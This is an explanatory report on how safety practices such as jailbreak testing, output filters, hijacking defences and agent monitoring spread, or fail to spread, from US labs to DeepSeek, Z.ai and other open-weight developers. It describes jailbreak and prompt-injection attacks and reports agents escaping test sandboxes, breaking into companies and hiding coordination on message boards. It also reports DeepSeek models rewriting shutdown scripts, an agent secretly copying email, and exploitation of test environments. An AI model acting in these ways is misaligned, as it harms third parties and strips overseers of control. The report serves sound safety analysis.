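# Whether Western safety lessons reach open-weight and Chinese AI developers

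## Safety lessons and the routes between AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Other developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who downloads the weights can run, study and change the model. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model however they like, including for cyberattacks. People often call such models "open source", but Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the label is loose because the developers usually keep their training data and code private.

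Chinese companies dominate open-weight releases. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. US laboratories have published detailed accounts of how their own systems failed, from jailbroken chatbots to agents that left their test environments. It is unclear whether developers elsewhere, and Western developers who publish their weights, avoid the same failures. A safety lesson here means a failure that one developer documented, together with the practice that would prevent a repeat.

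### Two kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. System-level safeguards run separately on the developer's servers. Filters may check a request before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it, and account checks may limit who gets access. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not these other safeguards.

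When OpenAI released its own open-weight models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune them (train them further on material the attackers chose) until they stopped refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. Businesses that want the protections OpenAI runs on its servers may have to build their own.

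Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Attacks and how to count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when it is used. If a tester uses a jailbreak on 100 harmful requests and 11 get a harmful answer, the rate is 11%.

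Agents, which are models that can use tools to send email, run code or browse the web over many steps, have a further weakness. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that this happens because agents receive the developer's instructions and outside data as one input, with no firm line between instructions to follow and data to read.

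How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the attacker. CAISI ran AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

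Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. If an attack has an independent 2% chance of working on each try, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of working at least once in 25 tries. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, independently on each try, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must have failed on every try. A low success rate from a single try with old attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. Two models' rates are comparable only if the tester used the same attacks on both, the same number of times.

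### Five lessons

Five lessons from the American record serve as the yardstick for each developer:

1. Test refusals against public jailbreaks, and add separate filters.
2. Test dangerous capabilities before release, and publish the results.
3. Harden agents against hijacking.
4. Monitor agents under test, because they can leave the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the test runs.
5. Answer outsiders who report flaws.

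Developers began using filters because refusal training could be bypassed. Researchers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and an automated method called GCG searches for strings of characters that stop a model from refusing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic responded by training one classifier to check the model's inputs and another to check its outputs. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the surrounding conversation and reserves the checks that need more compute for content flagged by a lighter check. The aim was to reduce compute and false alarms enough for a commercial service. By Anthropic's own account, the filters now meet that standard.

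Developers test a new model's capabilities before release because they cannot tell in advance what it can do, as Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Developers can also misjudge their safeguards. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents escaped from a sandbox it had tested and validated, by combining previously unknown flaws. Publication has also been slow. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google confirmed this only months later, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches of their own, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

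The jump from 11% to 81% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that a developer can fix an agent's known vulnerabilities and still leave it open to new attacks. Later models resisted attacks better but were still vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some attacks worked on several families of models.

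Hardening models against prompt injection may also have side effects. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected but was not sure that its training against prompt injection had contributed, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

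### The test breaches of 2026

Monitoring became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs without internet access started leaving files for one another in a shared store of software packages. They then found a way to reach the internet through the store, and by early July their activity had knocked it offline. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the agents' message board. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

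The test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents searched other companies' systems for answers, and from 11 July they moved through Hugging Face's servers. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

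OpenAI had the means to notice. It already used monitors to read its models' written reasoning during much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors. It also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, which the tests left out.

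OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching records of 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. Its models had not had to escape, because the test machines of its contractor Irregular were online. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, and it continued after concluding in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model attacked a real company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but says that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish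 this.

Meta followed on 5 August. It attributes its breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular calls this the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular also ran the test in which Gemini entered three companies' systems. One contractor's error thus affected at least two rival laboratories, and neither caught it at the time. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026) that she was surprised the companies had not watched their models in real time.

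AISI similarly counted 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, separates these cases by cause. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta accidentally left a connection open, and AISI deliberately switched the internet on. Martin sees the common failure as a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

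The rule about outside reports is based on an American failure that happened inside a company. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, a day after one of its alarms went off. This internal failure supports a rule about outsiders only by analogy. A warning is useless unless it reaches someone who can stop the run, and it is harder for an outsider to reach that person than for a colleague.

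### Knowing, adopting, behaving

A safety lesson can fail because the developer doesn't know it, doesn't adopt the practice, or adopts it without making the model behave better. OpenAI knew the value of monitoring and had adopted it for other work, but did not monitor the ExploitGym runs. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did remove dangerous cyber material from its model's training data, but the model still scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

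Outside tests show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer has read the safety literature or tried a practice that failed. Evidence of what developers know and which practices they adopt comes mostly from their own papers, model cards, incident reports and safety rules. This evidence can mislead, since a company can follow a practice without announcing it or claim to follow one when it doesn't.

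Outsiders can test more when a model's weights are open. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Chinese evaluation company Fangcun AI, makes this point in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He has a commercial interest in the claim, which is correct but incomplete. The weights don't show anything about the filters on the developer's paid service or whether anyone watched the agents during training. A test through the developer's service measures the model and its filters together, while a test of the downloaded model measures the model alone, so the same model can have two quite different attack success rates.

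### Routes between developers

Publication is the most open route. CAISI has released its improvements to AgentDojo for anyone to use, and Anthropic has described the design of its filters in papers. Incident reports can spread lessons quickly. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, then urged other laboratories to run similar reviews. Both companies are American and watch each other closely, so a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing may not respond as quickly.

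People carry know-how that papers do not record. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used to work for OpenAI, as Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Forums and shared tests can pass on unpublished information. The organisers of the hijacking contest gave laboratories the attack data on their own models and gave AISI and CAISI the full dataset. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that the contest ran repeatedly up to August 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the partners. Developers outside this group must rely on the published findings.

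Regulators can require a practice even if a developer sees no need for it. Webster quotes a Chinese regulation on generative AI that commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Regulatory pressure on open models is weaker in the United States. Reuters reported in August that the Trump administration had told developers its planned voluntary testing regime would not cover open-weight models.

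Safety lessons may also pass between developers through the models themselves. A developer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and if those answers include refusals, the new model may learn to refuse similar requests. It does not acquire the filters on the original developer's servers. Developers have also built directly on other companies' weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories began with Meta's Llama before training strong models of their own.

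Seven developers stand at the ends of these routes:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that surprised the industry in January 2025 with R1, a capable open-weight model that works through problems step by step.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Chinese company that makes the GLM models and released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.
- Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, makes Qwen, one of the most downloaded open-weight families, but held back the weights of its latest flagship.
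- Moonshot AI is a Chinese company whose models carry the name Kimi.
- OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, keeps its flagship models closed and released the two gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025.
- Meta, the American owner of Facebook, published the Llama models; The Information identified the model in its test breach as the newer Muse Spark 1.1.
- Mistral is a French company that has published the weights of many of its models.

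## DeepSeek's safeguards from R1 to V4.1

Outside testers have examined DeepSeek's models since R1 came out in January 2025, so readers can follow one developer's safeguards through almost two years of releases. The testers used different methods and their scores rarely match, but the trend toward stronger safeguards is fairly clear. R1 had very weak protection, a well-known jailbreak still worked on V4 in spring 2026, and the version DeepSeek released that August was much safer.

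### The first tests of R1

By the end of January 2025 Cisco, an American networking company that also sells security software for AI, had tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They ran the models at their least random setting so that others could reproduce the results. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

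The same program succeeded only 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). SecurityWeek put the remaining models between 36% and 96%. The model at 96% was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (TechRadar, *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*), whose weights are also public. On 50 requests, 96% means 48 successes, and R1's two extra successes are too few to rank it below Llama on safety. The test was almost as damning for an American open-weight model as for R1, though the headlines were about R1. Cisco also did not state whether it had used DeepSeek's own service or a copy of the weights, which would have had no filter around it.

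Other testers got lower numbers with other attacks. Enkrypt AI, a security company in Boston, obtained harmful content with 45% of its prompts and estimated that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*. Cisco and Enkrypt sell protection for AI systems, so alarming results are good for their business. But academic researchers with no product to sell also found, in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. They also used R1 to write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 and on small models from Google and Meta that had received more safety training.

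Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had damaged R1's safety mechanisms, but it ran no experiment to check. One of these methods was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The academic study offers a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had not given R1 extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. That is consistent with Cisco's suspicion, because the main difference between the two models is R1's reasoning training.

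Cisco's own researchers have since become more careful about single numbers like this. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) argues that the success rate of one-message attacks may not be enough to base safety decisions on. It found that the safeguards of closed frontier models also break down when an attacker persists over several messages.

### The filter around R1

DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 with a long safety report. At least some of the work behind the report came after the model's release, since DeepSeek copied several of the scores from an independent leaderboard in April 2025, three months after publishing the weights.

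The report is unusually useful because DeepSeek tested R1 twice, once alone and once with what it calls the risk control system, a filter that runs on its official service. The filter works in three steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords.
2. If a keyword matches, the software sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards.
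3. V3 names any standard that the answer breaks, and the system decides on that basis whether to withdraw the exchange.

The standards cover areas including weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm and invented medical advice, and require answers to comply with local laws and policies. DeepSeek put jailbreaks first on the list, requiring V3 to consider whether the user manipulated the model into an unsafe answer. So by 2025 DeepSeek knew about jailbreaks and that a model's own refusals would not stop them all.

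V3 reviews an exchange only if the user's message contains one of the keywords, so an attacker can avoid review by leaving them out. Anthropic's classifiers check inputs and outputs whether or not a keyword appears. DeepSeek nevertheless found that its filter improved safety considerably, especially against jailbreaks.

The filter's effect is clearest on HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 for safety with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score largely to copyright, because R1 will write out the lyrics of a well-known song on request and HarmBench counts that as unsafe. When DeepSeek scored R1 with its written reasoning hidden, the score without the filter rose to 58.0, so a good part of the unsafe text was in the reasoning that R1 displays before its answer.

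DeepSeek concluded from six public benchmarks that R1 was about as safe as other leading models. That holds for its service, where R1 runs with a filter and averaged 95.0, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and OpenAI's o1 (93.6). Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9, the lowest score in the comparison.

The copyright explanation also does not cover DeepSeek's other test. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. GPT-4o graded the answers as unsafe, safe or refused, and in a sample its grades matched those of human graders more than 95% of the time.

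| System | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

R1 on its own gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the questions, and to 28.9% of those about illegal and criminal acts, without any jailbreak. V3 did better, so DeepSeek's own figures support the academic finding that R1 was less safe than V3.

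The filter cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raised refusals by 21.7, so the extra five points must have replaced answers that GPT-4o had graded as safe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly as few unsafe answers as the filtered R1 and refused far less often, which suggests that Claude's safety came mostly from better answers rather than from blocking.

The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, because the figures for other companies' models reflect any filters those companies run. Even so, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, another Chinese open-weight model, gave unsafe answers about half as often as R1, so a Chinese developer could evidently do better at the time.

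The filter is a separate program on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads R1 gets only the model in the first row of the table. DeepSeek recommends that businesses build a similar system and published its full review prompt for them to copy. A careful business may well do so, but an attacker who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

Outsiders can also add safeguards to published weights. Huawei and Zhejiang University did this in September 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Safe, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). They gave R1 further training meant to satisfy the Chinese government's content rules, which cover politically sensitive material as well as crime. They say the new version blocks nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat and more than 40% of jailbreak attempts, and scores within 1% of the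 original on several capability tests. If those figures hold, the added training reduced R1's ability very little but left more than half of the jailbreaks working.

### CAISI's comparison with American models

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, the same month as the Nature paper. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

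According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines rather than using the developers' services. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three models. The evaluation therefore compared DeepSeek's models without their filter to three American models that probably had their developers' protections. This fairly represents what a business gets if it downloads DeepSeek's weights or rents access to GPT-5, but it favours the American companies as a comparison of how well each company trained its models.

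When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. (TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%, which may describe separate parts of the evaluation.) R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1, released about three months later, did worse, so DeepSeek's models were not getting steadily harder to jailbreak.

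The second result was that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American frontier models to be hijacked into following an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The missing filter probably explains little of this gap, because DeepSeek designed it to catch harmful conversations by matching words in the user's message, whereas a hijacker's instructions arrive in an email or a web page. The gap must come mostly from how the companies trained their models, or from protections against hijacking that DeepSeek did not have.

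CAISI was not neutral. A presidential plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release to declare that American AI dominates. But its jailbreak result is consistent with DeepSeek's own tables, where R1 also did badly without the filter. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so any weakness in their safeguards mattered more.

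### V3.2 and the old jailbreak in V4

DeepSeek released V3.2 at the start of December 2025 and described it as only slightly behind the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to find out. The article judged that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers should test anyway because they cannot take back an open-weight model that turns out to have crossed a threshold.

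The omission is consistent with DeepSeek's long safety report on R1. For that report, DeepSeek tested whether R1 gives unsafe answers about crime, discrimination, self-harm and family ethics. It did not test whether R1 could give real help to someone building a biological weapon or breaking into a network, which is what Transformer had in mind. Judging by what it had published, DeepSeek had never run a dangerous-capability test.

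V4 followed on 24 April 2026. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) found it clearly behind the leading American models and perhaps no better than its Chinese rivals. CAISI, which also evaluated V4, estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Malicious users can still do a good deal of harm with a model that far behind, since the American models of eight months earlier were already strong at coding.

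FAR.AI, an American research group, tested the safeguards of V4 Pro, the flagship version, within weeks of its release. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they used any of three simple jailbreaks, it complied in 98–100% of cases in every field. Each jailbreak took at most two and a half hours to prepare and required no expertise in machine learning. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

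The perfect refusal rate shows that DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro to recognise harmful requests. Someone who tried a few blunt questions would have thought the model very safe. But the training failed when the same request came in a different form, which is the failure that had led American developers to add classifiers.

Someone had written one of the three jailbreaks for V3.2 and shared it on social media. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro, with a success rate of 100%. Struppek and colleagues concluded that any update to the safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. This is the clearest evidence that DeepSeek had not adopted the practice of testing new models against public jailbreaks. Trying this one would have taken its staff perhaps fifteen minutes, the time FAR.AI gave for the attack.

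FAR.AI also ran its attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where DeepSeek could have filtered the requests. Either the filter described in the R1 paper did not cover the API, or the jailbreaks got past it. The usual excuse for open-weight models, that nobody can enforce a filter on someone else's computer, does not apply to this test. It does apply to the copies of V4 Pro that people had already downloaded, which DeepSeek cannot patch.

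### The safer models of August and October 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, a new version of V4 Pro, on 13 August 2026. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) describes mixed benchmark results but strong performance at finding security vulnerabilities, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers.

DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to design and run safety tests of this version. Concordia published the results in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia still has a commercial relationship to protect. It has signed formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. But Concordia was publishing risk scores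 for DeepSeek long before this commission. Its platform has tracked DeepSeek and 14 other developers since 2025, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

Concordia covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It compared the August model with the April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it tested with and without additional protections around the model. In all five areas, the August model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might make certain dual-use laboratory work easier, such as working out why an experiment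 had failed.

Concordia found that safety had improved substantially since April, but the improvement did not hold up well under attack. When Concordia adapted its jailbreaks to the model, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Without them it broke safety rules much more often, and a user who downloads the weights can leave them off. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, set this warning beside FAR.AI's earlier result. The two are consistent, since DeepSeek improved the model's ordinary safety much more than its resistance to determined attackers.

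Concordia also tested whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown. In such tests, an agent works on a task, learns that a script is about to shut it down, and has enough access to the computer to change the script. Testers worry that an agent will do so because shutdown is people's last means of control if a system goes wrong. V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Both figures are for the same version, so they do not show improvement over time.

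A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found very similar behavior in a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of the model. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The figure dropped to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company.

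The 39% and the 40% come from different models and tests, and the near match is probably luck. The two falls are more informative. Fangcun lowered the rate with a sentence in the instructions and Concordia lowered it with guardrails, both of which the deployer has to add. An instruction is free and also works on downloaded weights, so the 2% is encouraging for any business that knows to include it, though the rate is still 39% for those who don't think of the problem. The fall to 2% also suggests that the model mostly resisted because nobody had told it whether the task or the shutdown came first.

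In a long-running task, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program. The researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". Still, the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. Global Times reported that it approached or matched leading closed models in some areas. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told the newspaper that training alone cannot make agents safe and that someone also has to monitor them while they run. This matters for V4.1 Flash because it is widely used. Fangcun described it as the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

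Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, and Concordia saw this frequently on its shutdown benchmark. A Fudan University study found the same ability in DeepSeek and Meta models, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). The shutdown figures could therefore be too high or too low, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or treat the scenario as a game.

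### Which lessons DeepSeek has adopted

DeepSeek had already adopted a separate filter on its official service by 2025, and it published the design. It also tested R1 against jailbreaks for the Nature paper. But testing each new model against public jailbreaks would have caught the one that FAR.AI reused in May 2026, so DeepSeek either stopped this testing or never made it routine. The August model, released three months after FAR.AI published, is safer, but there is no evidence that FAR.AI's work led to the improvement.

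Dangerous-capability tests came much later. The R1 report contained none, the documentation for V3.2 did not mention any, and the first that DeepSeek is known to have arranged are Concordia's. Concordia's report is thorough and public, but the lesson also calls for testing before release, and Concordia published about fifteen weeks after the model came out, when the weights were already available to download. Tencent, by comparison, had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release in the same month, as Stan noted.

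There is little sign that DeepSeek has adopted lessons about agent hijacking. CAISI's result of September 2025 was public and specific, and hijacking was a recognised problem by then. The safety report on R1 covers filters, public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own question set, performance in different languages and jailbreaks, but not hijacking. Hijacking is not among Concordia's five areas either. The closest evidence from the later tests is Fangcun's finding that V4.1 Flash could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

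It is not known whether DeepSeek monitors its own agents during tests. This matters because Concordia audited the logs of its own tests and found that V4 Pro 0813 tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it found few exact shortcuts and no escape. OpenAI's agents did the same on a far larger scale before they reached Hugging Face. Concordia caught the behaviour by reading the logs. To catch it during training, DeepSeek would have to read its own logs, because nobody outside the company can see them.

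DeepSeek's record on answering outsiders is mixed. It did not respond to requests for comment from Fortune in February 2025, from Reuters about Fangcun's tests, or from the South China Morning Post about Concordia's. This proves little, since a company can ignore journalists and still read the reports. The jailbreak that worked on both V3.2 and V4 Pro is better evidence that public warnings either did not reach the people who trained the models or did not change what they did. However, in 2026 DeepSeek paid an outside tester to look for faults and gave up the right to change the tester's findings.

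## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and its uneven safeguards

In spring 2026 an old public jailbreak still worked on every try against DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after V4, and public jailbreaks were much less effective against it. But GLM-5.2 helped with dangerous work when the request did not sound malicious, so an attacker often did not need a jailbreak.

### The company and the model

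Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Investors paying that price expect fast growth, which gives Z.ai a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

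Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall ability similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber ability similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Britain's AISI similarly estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

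Early testers at the companies Graphistry and Semgrep were more impressed, finding GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The gap was wider when CAISI tested whether models could write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to take control of a system. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. It could therefore help an attacker, though less than the best closed models could without their filters.

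### Hijacking attacks

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. As it did with DeepSeek, CAISI ran the weights on its own servers without extra filters, but it tested the closed American models with the protections that ordinary customers get.

CAISI first ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hid instructions in this data and checked whether the agent carried out any part of the attacker's task. It drew on 31 publicly available attacks and combined four attacker goals with three hiding places. For each combination, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and tested it on another set, so that a lucky result during selection could not inflate the score. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

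That is a good result, but public attacks are the easiest for a developer to train against. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also held up well against known attacks until testers wrote new ones for it. CAISI therefore also used a program that wrote new attacks for each model, tried them in turn and tracked the most successful. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI repeated this search five times, but the evidence is narrow because every run used the same attacker goal and the same place to hide the attack. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models.

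### Malicious questions and exploit work

To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 single-message cyber requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Every request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work and a request without a stated purpose could come from either.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one, but GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. Because a model can comply with a jailbroken request without giving a useful answer, CAISI also counted how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appeared in each response. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker with only public jailbreaks would have gained little from them.

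The next test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI ran 10 of these tasks and counted how many steps each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

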